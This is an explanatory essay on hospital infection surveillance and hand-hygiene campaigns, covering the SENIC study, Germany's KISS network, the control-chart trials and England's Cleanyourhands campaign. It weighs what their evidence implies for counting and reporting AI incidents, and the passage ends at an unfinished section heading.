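# Hospital infection surveillance and hand-hygiene campaigns as evidence for AI incident reporting

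## Hospital infections, audit and feedback, and the question for AI

A healthcare-associated infection is one that a patient acquires through care, which in practice usually means one that appears more than 48 hours after admission. On any given day in 2023, about 1 in 38 patients in American hospitals had at least one, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in its data summary *HAIs*, estimates the year's total at 518,000. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control estimates in *Each year, 4.3 million patients in hospitals in the EU/EEA are affected* that 4.3 million patients a year acquire such infections in the European Union and European Economic Area. That estimate comes from a separate survey and is not directly comparable with the American one.

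American hospitals developed infection-control programmes during the 1950s and refined them over the next two decades. In 1976 the commission that accredits hospitals made such a programme one of its standards, according to CDC's *Public Health Focus*. The core of a programme is surveillance, which means continuously and systematically searching for cases under a fixed definition and giving the results to those who can act on them. Hospitals also use a related method, audit and feedback, which means measuring practice against a standard and giving the results to the people measured. They apply it mainly to hand cleaning.

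Hospital infection surveillance and hand-hygiene campaigns both assume that people will reduce a type of failure if they learn how often it happens. Hospitals have tested this assumption for half a century through trials, national campaigns and penalty schemes. The results range from large falls in infection to no effect. Companies and governments have begun to count AI system failures on much the same assumption.

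### How infections spread and why they recur

Microbes spread between patients mainly on the hands of staff, in five steps. The microbes are on one patient's skin or have fallen onto objects nearby. They pass to a worker's hands. They survive there for at least several minutes. The worker then cleans those hands badly, uses the wrong product or forgets to clean them. Finally, the hands touch another patient or an object in direct contact with that patient.

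Devices give microbes a way past the skin. A central line is a catheter that sits in a large vein, often for days, so that staff can give drugs and fluids. CDC's *Background Information* (2011), part of its guidelines on catheters, lists four routes of contamination. The most common route with short-term catheters is along the outside of the tube, where organisms migrate from the patient's skin. Hands, fluids or other devices can also contaminate the catheter or its hub, the connector where staff attach tubing. Less often, microbes arrive through the blood from an infection elsewhere in the body, and in rare cases they arrive in the infused fluid. Once on the catheter, many species produce a biofilm, a sticky layer that shields them from immune cells and antibiotics. However, the American Hospital Association (AHA), summarising CDC's 2023 survey, reported that 61% of infections had no link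 to a device or procedure.

Hospital infections recur because opportunities for transmission are so frequent. Clack, Scotoni and colleagues (2017), in *"First-person view" of pathogen transmission and hand hygiene*, fitted eight nurses and two doctors in intensive care at the University Hospital Zurich with forehead cameras and logged every surface their hands touched during 296.5 minutes of care. There were 4,222 contacts, an average of one every 4.2 seconds. On 291 occasions a hand moved from outside the patient's zone (the patient and the objects immediately around the bed) to something inside it, and staff had cleaned the hand first in 14 cases, or 5%. On 217 occasions a hand went to a critical site, such as a wound or the access point of a catheter, and staff had cleaned the hand first in three cases.

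The participants cleaned their hands often, about 20 times an hour, but for a median of 11 seconds rather than the recommended 20 to 30. Clack and colleagues calculated that rubbing for the full recommended time would have taken up almost a fifth of active care. The sample was small, at ten people in one hospital, and the cameras recorded contacts, not microbes. Most such contacts presumably harm nobody, and when an infection does follow, it appears days later and nobody can trace it to a particular hand. A nurse who skips a hand rub therefore almost never sees a consequence, and so cannot learn from the mistake in the ordinary way. Surveillance is an attempt to provide the missing feedback.

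### The five moments for hand hygiene

Staff cannot clean their hands every four seconds, so they need a rule for when it matters most. *'My five moments for hand hygiene'* (2007) set one out, building on tools from the Swiss national hand-hygiene campaign that the World Health Organization (WHO) had expanded for use worldwide. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *5 Moments for Hand Hygiene* (2022) gives the moments as follows:

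1. before touching a patient
2. before a procedure
3. after a procedure or a risk of exposure to body fluids
4. after touching a patient
5. after touching a patient's surroundings

Cleaning hands before caring for a patient protects the patient. Before a procedure, it also protects them from their own germs, which a needle or tube could carry into the body. Cleaning hands afterwards protects the worker and the surroundings, which in turn helps protect the next patient.

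The five moments also make an audit possible. An observer on the ward counts the opportunities (occasions when at least one of the moments calls for clean hands) and notes how often staff clean their hands. WHO's *Hand Hygiene Technical Reference Manual* calculates hand-hygiene compliance as the share of opportunities at which staff cleaned their hands. If a nurse goes straight from one patient to another, "after touching a patient" and "before touching a patient" count as one opportunity.

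A ward's hand-hygiene score depends on how finely the observer divides the work. An audit typically treats a dressing change as a single task, with hand cleaning due before and after it, while the Zurich cameras recorded a series of separate contacts. A ward could therefore score well in an audit and badly on video, with both scores correct. There is also less evidence for the choice of moments than their wide use suggests. Gannon, MacKay and colleagues (2024) observed in *Connecting Pathogen Transmission and Performance of the WHO's 'My 5 Moments'* that little research had assessed the effectiveness of all five.

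### Five links between a failure and its correction

A programme that sets out to make infections rarer by measuring them has to complete a loop of five links.

1. Define the failure. A case definition is the set of written criteria that decide whether an event counts. In CDC's *Current HAI Progress Report*, for instance, a bloodstream infection with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, counts as hospital-onset only if staff took the specimen on or after the fourth day of admission.
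2. Find the cases. Someone goes through laboratory results and patient records looking for every event that fits the definition. Incident reporting is weaker at this point: people or firms notify a failure they have noticed, and nobody searches systematically for the rest.
3. Divide by exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the failure, such as days on which patients had a catheter.
4. Report the result back to people who can do something about it.
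5. Change practice.

A programme can succeed at one step and fail at the next. The CDC defines surgical infections precisely, but its national ratios exclude infections found after discharge unless the patient returns to the same hospital. A hospital that sends patients home sooner may therefore record fewer infections without preventing any. Another hospital may find every case and compute exact rates, but never share them outside the infection-control office. Surgeons may read their rates and not know what to change. Or a ward may thoroughly change habits that had little to do with its infections. When a trial of such a programme finds no effect, any of these failures could be the reason, and each needs a different remedy.

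### Rates and the standardised infection ratio

Suppose that an intensive care unit finds 6 central-line infections, meaning bloodstream infections attributed to a central line, over 2,400 catheter-days. One catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day. The rate is

6 ÷ 2,400 × 1,000 = 2.5 infections per 1,000 catheter-days.

Dividing by catheter-days keeps a busy unit from looking like a dangerous one. A larger unit with 12 infections in 6,000 catheter-days has twice as many infections as the first unit but a lower rate, 2.0 per 1,000 catheter-days. The division can also conceal an improvement. If the first unit removes catheters that patients no longer need, and both infections and catheter-days fall by a third, to 4 and 1,600, the rate is still 2.5 although two fewer patients fell ill. CDC therefore publishes a separate ratio for device use.

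Crude rates are a poor way to compare units, because some treat far sicker patients than others. *Understanding the HAI Data*, a guide from the Texas health department (DSHS), gives this as the reason for using the standardised infection ratio instead. The ratio is the observed number of infections divided by the number predicted for a unit of that type with that much exposure. If the prediction for the unit above is 4, its ratio is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which means it had 50% more infections than predicted.

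The prediction comes from a statistical model that CDC fits to national data from a single baseline year. CDC's *Obtaining the number of predicted events for the Standardized Infection Ratio (SIR)* (2024) gives a simple example, for MRSA bloodstream infections in small rural-type hospitals with 25 beds or fewer:

predicted infections = exp(−11.3451 + 0.9991*a* + 0.8824*b*) × patient-days

Here *a* is 1 if the hospital recorded any community-onset cases (infections that began outside the hospital) among its outpatients, and 0 otherwise; *b* is the same for inpatients. The model predicts about 1.2 infections per 100,000 patient-days for a hospital with neither kind of case and about 7.8 for a hospital with both. The same number of infections would therefore give the first hospital a ratio more than six times as high as the second's.

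A ratio of 1.0 means only that a hospital had as many infections as the model predicts from baseline-year data, not that the number was acceptable. Ratios based on small counts also need to be read with caution. If the true expected number in the worked example is 4, chance alone will produce 6 or more infections in about one period out of five, so a ratio of 1.5 based on six cases is weak evidence of a problem. CDC therefore tests its ratios for statistical significance.

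### Process measures and outcome measures

Compliance is a process measure, which records whether staff did what should prevent harm, while infection is the outcome, the harm itself. Hospitals track compliance because it can be observed much more often than infection. A unit with ten central lines in place at any time and a rate of 2.5 infections per 1,000 catheter-days will see one infection every 40 days on average, far too few to show within a month whether anything has improved. An observer can watch dozens of opportunities for hand cleaning in an afternoon.

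Hand-hygiene compliance may rise without reducing infections. Higher compliance reduces infections only if hands were carrying the microbes, staff clean them at the moments that matter, and staff behave the same way when no one is observing them. Researchers still don't know how much infection falls for a given rise in compliance. In *WHO Global Research Agenda for Hand Hygiene Improvement in Health Care*, Allegranzi, Tartari and colleagues (2025) put a list of research priorities to a panel of 105 specialists. The relationship between compliance and infection was among the topics that drew more than 90% agreement. Some 16 years after WHO issued its global hand-hygiene guidelines, Allegranzi and colleagues called for robust studies to establish cause and measure the size of the effect.

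### Why a fall in infections does not show that a programme worked

When infections drop by a third after a hospital starts a programme, the managers may be right to credit the programme, but such a drop has several other common causes.

Infections may have been falling already and would have kept falling without the programme. Such a change is called a secular trend, and American hospitals have had a pronounced one. *Hospital acquired infections continue long term decline across US*, on the website Human Progress, quotes figures from the *New England Journal of Medicine* showing that 1 in 25 patients had an infection on a given day in 2011, 1 in 31 in 2015 and 1 in 38 in 2023. *CDC survey data show decline in healthcare-associated infections at US hospitals*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, reports that in the 151 hospitals surveyed in both 2015 and 2023, patients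 in 2023 were 27% less likely to have an infection, after adjustment for other factors. Patients in the 2023 survey were also older and stayed longer, which should have pushed the figure up. A hospital that launched almost any programme in 2016 could have expected a fall by 2023, even if the programme had no effect. Infections rose during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, so managers who began a programme in 2021 could easily have credited it with the recovery. The national decline may also be partly due to such programmes, which makes it even harder to separate one programme's effect from the trend.

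Hospitals also tend to act after an unusually high infection count. Part of such a count is bad luck, so the next one is usually lower even if nothing is done, an effect called regression to the mean. Imagine 100 units that each average 4 infections a quarter over the long run. By luck alone, about five of them will record 8 or more in any one quarter. If managers send those five units help that has no effect, they will still average about 4 the next quarter, and infections will appear to have halved.

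The recorded number of infections can also fall while patients get ill as often as before, because the case definition changed, an auditor was less diligent or a doctor ordered fewer blood tests. Better surveillance can have the opposite effect and make care look worse. CDC warns that states that check hospital records more vigorously are more likely to find infections and may have higher ratios as a result.

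A control group solves much of this problem. If the rate falls from 5.0 to 3.0 per 1,000 catheter-days in hospitals with a programme, and from 5.0 to 3.5 over the same months in similar hospitals without one, the best estimate of the programme's effect is a reduction of 0.5, a quarter of the apparent fall. Assigning hospitals at random strengthens the comparison, because recent bad luck and energetic managers should then be about equally common in both groups. Researchers usually randomise whole wards or hospitals, since colleagues share habits and their patients share germs. Even with randomisation, changes in how infections are counted can distort the result unless both groups use the same methods to look for them.

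Health services are often reluctant to deny half their hospitals a programme they believe in. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the hospitals eventually get the programme, but groups of them start at different times, in random order. With twelve hospitals, three might start in April, three in July, three in October and three in January. In August the researchers can compare the six hospitals that have started with the six that have not, and each hospital with its own past. Any trend unrelated to the programme also shows up in the hospitals still waiting, so the analysis can subtract it. But the programme is always more common late in the trial than early, so if the researchers model the trend badly, some of it ends up in their estimate of the effect. Once the last group has started, there are also no untreated hospitals left to compare against to see whether the benefit lasts.

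### AI incidents and the question they raise

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting basic, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

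Of the five links, AI has made the most progress on the definition, but the main catalogues still disagree about it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts "near harm" as an incident, while the OECD's monitor classifies events that could plausibly have caused harm separately as hazards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) advises researchers to take this difference into account before they count anything. The OECD's monitor finds its cases in news coverage. A count of news stories has no denominator, and it can double because failures doubled, because use of AI doubled or because journalists became interested. Perset and colleagues also state that their framework gives no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action after an incident, so others would have to supply the last link. Some AI failures are easier to measure, such as robotaxi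 collisions per mile driven and wrong answers on a test that developers repeat with each new model.

The hospital evidence is relevant to all of them, but more to some than to others. A hospital has to change the habits of thousands of people, shift after shift, whereas a developer can change every copy of a system at once. A hospital can also have someone search its records for unreported infections, but for many AI failures no one has the access or the duty to do the same. The question is which hospital results should hold for deployed AI systems despite these differences, and in particular when counting a recurring failure and reporting the count back makes that failure rarer.

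## Surveillance with results reported back, from the SENIC study to later trials

In the early 1970s, CDC began the first large test of infection surveillance, the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control, or SENIC ("nosocomial" means hospital-acquired). CDC wanted to know how far infection-control programmes had spread among American hospitals and whether they had reduced infections. In 1992, CDC still described SENIC as the only controlled study of the subject.

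### The SENIC study

Researchers first sent hospitals a questionnaire and scored the answers on two scales, one for surveillance and one for control measures. They sorted the hospitals into 16 groups by score and drew 338 at random from those groups. Reviewers then read the records of about 339,000 patients, some admitted in 1970 and others in 1975 or 1976, and looked for signs of infection. This gave the researchers comparable figures even for hospitals that had never counted their own infections. If the programmes worked, infection rates should have risen less, or fallen further, in hospitals with strong programmes than in those with weak ones.

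The main results came out in 1985. Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985), in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections*, reported that intensive programmes went with lower rates of urinary infection, surgical wound infection, pneumonia and bloodstream infection, after adjustment for other characteristics of the hospitals and their patients. An effective programme had four components:

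- organised surveillance and control activities
- a trained and effective infection-control physician
- one infection-control nurse for every 250 beds
- a system for reporting infection rates to surgeons

Haley's team calculated that programmes with these components reduced infection rates by 32%. In hospitals without effective programmes, the overall rate rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976. Few hospitals had very effective programmes, so only 6% of the country's roughly two million annual infections were being prevented.

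The national estimate suggests that the 32% reduction is relative to the infections that would occur if no hospital had an effective programme, rather than to the 1970 rate. Haley's team estimated that universal adoption would prevent another 26% of these infections on top of the 6%, which makes 32% in total. If a hospital had 5 infections per 100 patients in 1970, an 18% rise without a programme would take it to 5.9 by 1976. A programme that cut this figure by 32% would bring it down to 4.0, only 20% below the 1970 rate, so almost half of the benefit would come from preventing the rise.

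Very few hospitals can have achieved the full 32% reduction. According to CDC, only 0.2% of American hospitals in the mid-1970s had programmes effective against all four types of infection. A simple random sample of 338 hospitals would on average include fewer than one of them. SENIC's sample may have included a few more, because the researchers drew it from groups with different scores, but the 32% presumably combines separate estimates for each type of infection rather than coming from a sizeable group of model hospitals.

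### How far SENIC supports the case for feedback

Hospitals chose their own programmes. One that hired a trained physician and enough nurses in the early 1970s probably also had money and managers who worried about safety, and it may have improved in other ways over the same years. Comparing each hospital with its own past removes the effect of fixed advantages, such as healthier patients, but not the effect of a hospital already improving faster than others.

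Hospitals also tended to have the components together, which makes it hard to say how much any one of them contributed. Reporting rates to surgeons was listed as a component only because of its apparent effect on wound infections. For pneumonia, urinary infections and bloodstream infections, SENIC is evidence for staffed programmes of surveillance and control, but provides little evidence about feedback to clinicians.

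Doctors were also ordering more tests. UT Southwestern's *Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC Project)*, a list of the project's publications, includes a 1985 paper by the same team on how growing use of diagnostic tests between 1970 and 1976 led hospitals to recognise more infectious disease. Some of the 18% rise may therefore be infections that doctors would have missed in 1970. If testing grew equally everywhere, the comparison between hospitals still holds. If it grew faster in hospitals without programmes, perhaps because they had been testing less, the programmes would look more effective than they were. Faster growth in hospitals with programmes would have the opposite effect.

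A new surveillance programme might also change what doctors and nurses write in patients' records, and so change how many infections a reviewer finds there. Haley, Hooton and colleagues (1980), in *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program*, tested this in one hospital that was about to start its first programme. They identified infections among current patients before the programme began, and repeated the exercise in the same way exactly two years later. Reviewers then read the records of both groups of patients. The amount of relevant information in the records had not changed significantly, and neither had the reviewers' ability to spot infections or rule them out. Haley and colleagues concluded that any such effect must be small. However, the study covered only one hospital, and it does not address the general growth in testing.

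### The 1985 update

Hospitals adopted SENIC's recommendations unevenly. Haley, Morgan and colleagues compared a 1976 survey of all American hospitals with a 1983 survey of a random sample (*Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control*, 1985).

| | 1976 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an infection-control nurse per 250 beds | 22% | 57% |
| Hospitals monitoring surgical wound infections | 90% | 79% |
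| Hospitals reporting surgeon-specific rates to surgeons | 19% | 13% |
| Share of infections prevented nationally | 6% | 9% |

Hospitals had hired nurses but cut back on telling surgeons their results. Programmes capable of preventing wound infections did not become more common, although those capable of preventing the other three types of infection did. Cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation. CDC cited an estimate that programmes in all American hospitals would cost $243 million a year in 1985 dollars, while the infections cost about $4 billion, so preventing 6% of infections would cover the expense.

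Surgeon-specific reporting remained controversial. Relias Media's *CDC balks at endorsing surgeon-specific SSI rates* reports that CDC declined to endorse it in guidelines on surgical infections, even though one study had credited it with a 49% reduction. CDC's lead author worried that the figures could reflect unfairly on surgeons who operate on higher-risk patients.

### Germany's surveillance network

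Germany started a national network, KISS (Krankenhaus-Infektions-Surveillance-System), in 1997. Hospitals joined voluntarily, counted infections using shared definitions and received confidential reports that compared them with national figures. *Effectiveness of a nationwide nosocomial infection surveillance system for reducing nosocomial infections* (2006) covers 150 intensive care units and 133 surgical departments that took part for at least three years.

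| Infection | Rate in first year | Change by third year |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in ventilated patients | 11.2 per 1,000 ventilator-days | −29% |
| Central-line infection | 2.1 per 1,000 catheter-days | −20% |
| Surgical infection | 1.6 per 100 operations | −28% |

These falls are close to SENIC's 32%, but the analysis has no comparison group, so a broader decline in infections or a bad year before joining could account for some of the improvement. It also leaves out units that dropped out before three years, and those making no progress may have been the most likely to leave.

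Gastmeier, Schwab and colleagues (2009), in *Reproducibility of the Surveillance Effect to Decrease Nosocomial Infection Rates*, compared units that started surveillance in different years to try to rule out the influence of any particular period. Ventilator pneumonia fell significantly in both starting periods, and central-line infections in two out of three. Infections after caesarean sections fell in all three periods, but those after keyhole gallbladder surgery did not fall significantly in any. Falls across several starting periods make a single event, such as a new guideline, an unlikely cause. A steady national decline is much harder to rule out, because it would produce a fall over three years whenever a unit joined.

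Units' starting infection rates are more informative. If surveillance causes the fall, units that join late should start with rates about as high as the early joiners did, but if care is improving everywhere, they should start lower. *The step from a voluntary to a mandatory national nosocomial infection surveillance system* (Schwab, Gastmeier and colleagues, 2012) describes a rule change for German neonatal units that provides a rough test. In September 2005 a joint committee of healthcare providers and insurers made participation in surveillance a condition of payment for units that treat babies weighing under 1,500 grams. The number of participating units rose from 49 in 2005 to 152 in 2006.

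Schwab and colleagues compared 26 units that had volunteered for the network between 2000 and 2002 with 95 that joined in 2006. Between the first and third years, bloodstream infections fell by 22% among the volunteers and by 19% among the later joiners, after adjustment, so volunteers' enthusiasm cannot be the main reason for the fall. However, the later group started at 4.9 infections per 1,000 patient-days, which was already lower than the volunteers' third-year rate of 6.0, down from 7.7 in their first year.

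Part of that gap may reflect easier cases, since the later joiners were smaller units and their babies were slightly heavier on average. But an improvement in neonatal care throughout the country would also produce such a gap, and Schwab and colleagues accept that medical and technical advances may have contributed to the falls. The German data are compatible with a real effect of surveillance but cannot show its size.

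The National Surgical Quality Improvement Program, a similar scheme, sends hospitals reports on their surgical outcomes. MDedge's *Hospital participation in surgical quality program results in minimal improvements* discusses two studies in which American researchers compared participating hospitals with matched hospitals outside the program. According to the commentary, the most likely explanation for the disappointing results is that feedback is necessary but not sufficient, because many hospitals lack the skills to change how they work. Infection Control Today, reporting on one of the studies, mentions another possible explanation, that care was improving at all hospitals.

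### How a control chart signals a change

Two large randomised trials have since tested a more sophisticated kind of feedback based on the control chart, a tool the American physicist Walter Shewhart devised for industry. A complication rate rises and falls by chance even when care has not changed, so staff who react to every rise will waste effort. A control chart plots the rate over time, with lines marking how far chance alone would normally move it.

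Suppose a surgical department performs 400 operations a quarter and 10% of its patients usually have a complication. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical chance variation, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

The chart has a central line at 10%, warning lines two standard deviations away, at 7% and 13%, and control lines three standard deviations away, at 5.5% and 14.5%. Under the rules of the French trial, one point beyond a control line counts as a signal, and so do two out of three successive points beyond a warning line. A quarter at 15% therefore calls for a special inquiry, but a quarter at 12% does not, although it means eight more patients with complications than usual. A signal that the rate is unusually low is useful too, since staff can find out what went well and keep doing it.

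Rare events are harder to chart. In the American trial, each group of operations at each hospital averaged only about one infection a quarter. With so few infections, wide limits would miss most real increases, while narrow limits set off many false alarms.

### Early 2RIS: faster detection of surgical infections

The American trial, Early 2RIS, took place in 29 community hospitals in the south-eastern United States. Anderson, Ilieş and colleagues designed the trial because they considered traditional surveillance slow and prone to bias, and hoped that better charts would let hospitals act sooner. *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections*, by Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, describes how the team chose its charts by testing millions of combinations on 12 years of past data. The chosen pair used moving averages and limits only one standard deviation wide. It detected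 90% of the important increases in the test data, but 44% of its signals were false alarms. It also detected all 30 outbreaks in a set of past outbreaks, 29 of them before traditional surveillance had.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design with 105 clusters, each a group of related operations at one hospital. All clusters spent at least a year under traditional surveillance. Every three months, another batch of clusters added the new charts, which the team updated weekly. Epidemiologists screened the signals without knowing which hospital they came from. If a signal warranted investigation, staff checked the infected patients' care against ten recognised practices for preventing infection and sent recommendations to the surgical personnel.

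The charts found more problems but did not prevent infections. *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections*, the published trial report, covers 237,704 operations. There were 0.87 infections per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without. After adjustment for time and other factors, the rate with the charts was 1.10 times the rate without (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30), so the charts could plausibly have reduced infections by about 6% at most. They led to 74 formal investigations, against 24 from traditional surveillance.

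The process seems to have broken down at the last step, when hospitals had to change their practice. After 97 investigations that ended in written recommendations, hospitals followed all of the advice in 21 cases and some of it in another 73. Baker and colleagues blame a disconnect between the people who detected the clusters and the surgical staff whose support they needed.

It is also uncertain how much the advice would have achieved. At least one recommended practice was missing in 99% of the infections that staff examined, but some of these practices were rare throughout the group. For example, only 30% of the patients had been treated with a prevention checklist. Without the same figures for patients who did not get infections, nobody can tell which lapses caused infections.

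### SHEWHART: control charts in the hands of surgical teams

The French trial produced a better result. In *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, Duclos, Chollet and colleagues (2020) randomised 40 digestive surgery departments, 20 to control charts and 20 to usual care. They compared outcomes in 2014–15 with those in 2017–18 for 155,362 patients. The main measure combined in-hospital deaths, long intensive care stays, repeat operations and severe complications within 30 days of surgery.

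Each department in the chart group appointed a surgeon and one colleague to lead the work. The pair attended three training days, which included role play. They put the charts up in the operating room every quarter, ran team meetings and kept a log of changes. On average, departments held seven meetings of just under an hour and recorded 20 changes to care over the two years.

The share of patients with a major adverse event rose from 10.9% to 11.1% in the chart group and from 11.0% to 12.0% in the usual-care group. After Duclos and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of an event fell by 5% in the chart group and rose by 7% in the usual-care group, a change 11% more favourable with charts (95% confidence interval 4% to 17%). They estimate that the programme prevented one major adverse event for every 114 patients. The odds of death fell by 16% relative to usual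 care.

The nine departments that followed the programme most closely had a relative reduction of 16% in major adverse events, against 7% for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because departments were not randomly assigned to follow the programme closely, and a well-run department might have improved without any charts.

### Why the two trials may differ

The trials may not disagree about infections. SHEWHART found no clear change in severe complications, a category that included surgical infections and sepsis along with cardiac arrest and blood clots in the lungs (ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.07). The benefit appeared in deaths and intensive care stays. Duclos and colleagues suggest that hospital billing data record those events accurately but are less reliable for specific complications, so a real fall in infections could have gone unnoticed.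 Alternatively, teams may have become better at rescuing patients after a complication without preventing more complications.

The comparison groups also differed. Hospitals in Early 2RIS already had surveillance, specialist support and a report every six months before they received the charts. The trial tested whether faster and more sensitive detection adds anything to an existing system, so its result does not imply that surveillance itself is useless. The French control departments received no feedback from the trial, which left more room for improvement. They were also keen to take part, since the researchers enrolled the first 40 of 134 eligible departments to respond.

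The most important difference may be that surgeons in SHEWHART led the meetings and chose the changes themselves, whereas in Early 2RIS infection specialists detected a problem and sent recommendations to surgical staff. The SHEWHART charts produced a median of only three signals per hospital in two years, counting both directions, compared with an average of 20 recorded changes to care. A single signal may have prompted several changes, but many of them probably came from the meetings rather than the charts. Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that the extra attention to quality, rather than the charts themselves, could have improved outcomes. The trial cannot separate these effects because no department received the training and meetings without the charts.

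## England's hand-hygiene campaign and its infection targets, 2004 to 2008

From 2004, English hospitals took part in a national hand-hygiene campaign based on a programme at a single hospital in Geneva. During the same period they also faced an infection target, a new law and visits from government teams. By 2008 their rate of MRSA bloodstream infections had fallen by about half. Feedback was one part of this large effort, so its contribution is hard to isolate.

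### The Geneva programme

In the 1980s and 1990s, hospital staff usually cleaned their hands on fewer than half of the occasions that called for it. *Improving Adherence to Hand Hygiene Practice* (2001), by Didier Pittet of the University of Geneva Hospitals, lists earlier studies in which average compliance ranged from 16% on an open ward to 81% in one intensive care unit, with most figures below 50%.

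Pittet's own hospital began a hospital-wide programme in the mid-1990s that focused on putting alcohol hand rub at the bedside, where staff can use it without walking to a sink. In seven surveys between December 1994 and December 1997, observers recorded more than 20,000 opportunities for hand cleaning. Pittet and colleagues published the results in *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene* (2000). The figure for bloodstream infections comes from Walling's summary of the study, published in *Tips from Other Journals*.

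| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-hygiene compliance | 48% (1994) | 66% (1997) |
| Hand rub used per patient-day | 3.5 mL (1993) | 15.4 mL (1998) |
| Patients with a hospital infection when surveyed | 16.9% (1994) | 9.9% (1998) |
| MRSA transmissions per 10,000 patient-days | 2.16 | 0.93 |
| MRSA bloodstream infections per 10,000 patient-days | 0.74 | 0.24 |

Washing with soap and water stayed at the same level, so the improvement came from greater use of the hand rub. Compliance improved among nurses and nursing assistants but remained poor among doctors. Pittet and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to the bedside rub, a change in equipment rather than in information.

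In the study, missed opportunities for hand hygiene fell by about a third, from 52% to 34%, while MRSA transmission fell by 57%. Cleaner hands could reduce transmission more than proportionally, but the study had no comparison hospital, so other measures against MRSA or a long-term trend could also account for part of the fall.

### The Cleanyourhands campaign

The National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, launched Cleanyourhands in December 2004. By the end of June 2005 it had extended the campaign to all 187 acute trusts in England and Wales. (A trust is a National Health Service organisation that runs one or more hospitals.) The campaign had four main parts:

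- alcohol hand rub at the bedside
- posters reminding staff to clean their hands
- materials encouraging patients to remind staff
- regular audits of compliance, with feedback to staff

The agency refreshed the campaign in mid-2006, with more emphasis on audit and feedback, and relaunched it in October 2007 with new posters.

Stone, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of the national Cleanyourhands campaign to reduce Staphylococcus aureus bacteraemia*, followed the trusts from July 2004 to June 2008. They used an interrupted time series, which means measuring an outcome repeatedly before and after a change to see whether its level or trend shifts when the change occurs. Trusts joined the campaign in several waves. The rollout could have been a stepped-wedge trial if the order had been random and the gaps between waves longer, but the government wanted it done quickly.

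The study's baseline is weak because it covers only the six months before the national rollout, too short a time to establish whether infections were already rising or falling. Hospitals also received a national safety alert in September 2004, halfway through those six months, with instructions to put hand rub at bedsides.

Nobody had collected compliance figures nationally, so Stone and colleagues used each trust's purchases of soap and alcohol rub as a stand-in. Purchases reflect use at nights and weekends as well as during audits, and staff cannot raise them much by behaving well in front of an observer. But purchases do not measure whether staff cleaned their hands at the right moments, and they include rub that visitors use.

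Combined purchases of soap and rub rose from 21.8 to 59.8 mL per bed-day (one occupied bed for one day). English hospitals started with almost the same amount of rub as Geneva and ended with considerably more.

| | Start or peak | June 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol rub, mL per bed-day | 3.4 | 26.0 | more than sevenfold |
| Soap, mL per bed-day | 17.4 | 33.8 | +94% |
| MRSA bloodstream infections per 10,000 bed-days | 1.88 (peak) | 0.91 | −52% |
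| *C. difficile* infections per 10,000 bed-days | 16.75 (peak) | 9.49 | −43% |
| MSSA bloodstream infections per 10,000 bed-days | 2.67 | 3.0 | +12% |

*C. difficile* is a gut bacterium that causes diarrhoea, often after a course of antibiotics. MSSA and MRSA are both *Staphylococcus aureus*, but the usual antibiotics still work against MSSA. The infection figures cover England only.

Two of the falls start from a peak, so they look somewhat larger than they would from an average quarter. This matters most for *C. difficile*, because cases at first rose every winter and the study ended in June. Still, the fall in MRSA was widespread, and Stone and colleagues found no evidence that a few trusts accounted for most of it.

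### How much of the fall hand rub explains

To separate the campaign from everything else, Stone and colleagues modelled each trust's infections quarter by quarter against its purchases and the dates of other national measures. In the final year, each additional mL of rub per bed-day went with a rate ratio of 0.990 for MRSA, meaning a rate 1% lower. Ratios of this kind multiply, so the full rise in purchases would predict

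0.990^(26.0 − 3.4) = 0.990^22.6 ≈ 0.80,

or a fall of about 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.985 to 0.995, translates into a fall of between 11% and 29%. The observed fall was 52%, so even on this calculation most of it must have had other causes.

The calculation is also generous because it applies the final year's ratio to all four years. In each of the first three years, the estimated ratio was between 1.002 and 1.005, with no clear effect in either direction. Towards the end of the study, trusts were increasing their purchases by roughly 1.3 mL per bed-day each quarter, or about 5 mL over a year. If rub only began to work in the final year, and only that year's increase counts, the predicted fall is about 5%.

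The delay has plausible explanations. Stone and colleagues suggest that hand cleaning may have little effect until it passes some threshold, or that it slowly reduces the number of people who carry MRSA in and out of hospital. Trusts with an outbreak may also have bought extra rub, which would have hidden a benefit in the early years. However, purchases grew fastest during the rollout in 2005, when a direct effect should have been easiest to see. By 2007 trusts were under heavy pressure to reduce MRSA, and those that bought the most rub may also have been doing more of everything else that could reduce it.

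The results for *C. difficile* are another reason not to rely on any single ratio. Each extra mL of soap went with a 0.7% lower rate throughout the study, which would predict a fall of about 11% over the four years. This makes biological sense, because soap and water remove the bacterium's spores from hands and alcohol does not. But each extra mL of rub went with a 1% higher rate. If that association were causal, the rise in rub purchases would have increased *C. difficile* by about 25%, more than cancelling the benefit of soap.

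Rub is unlikely to have done such harm, particularly as hospitals were also buying more soap. A more likely explanation is that trusts that bought more of one product also bought more of the other, so the model could not reliably separate their effects. When Stone and colleagues analysed soap and rub separately, each was associated with less *C. difficile*.

The evaluation does not estimate the effect of audit and feedback separately, because every trust was supposed to receive the whole campaign. A randomised trial within the campaign did test feedback separately. After the national model adjusted for purchases, the campaign's phases had no further association with infection rates, including the 2006 phase, which put more emphasis on feedback.

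### The MRSA target, the Health Act and hospital visits

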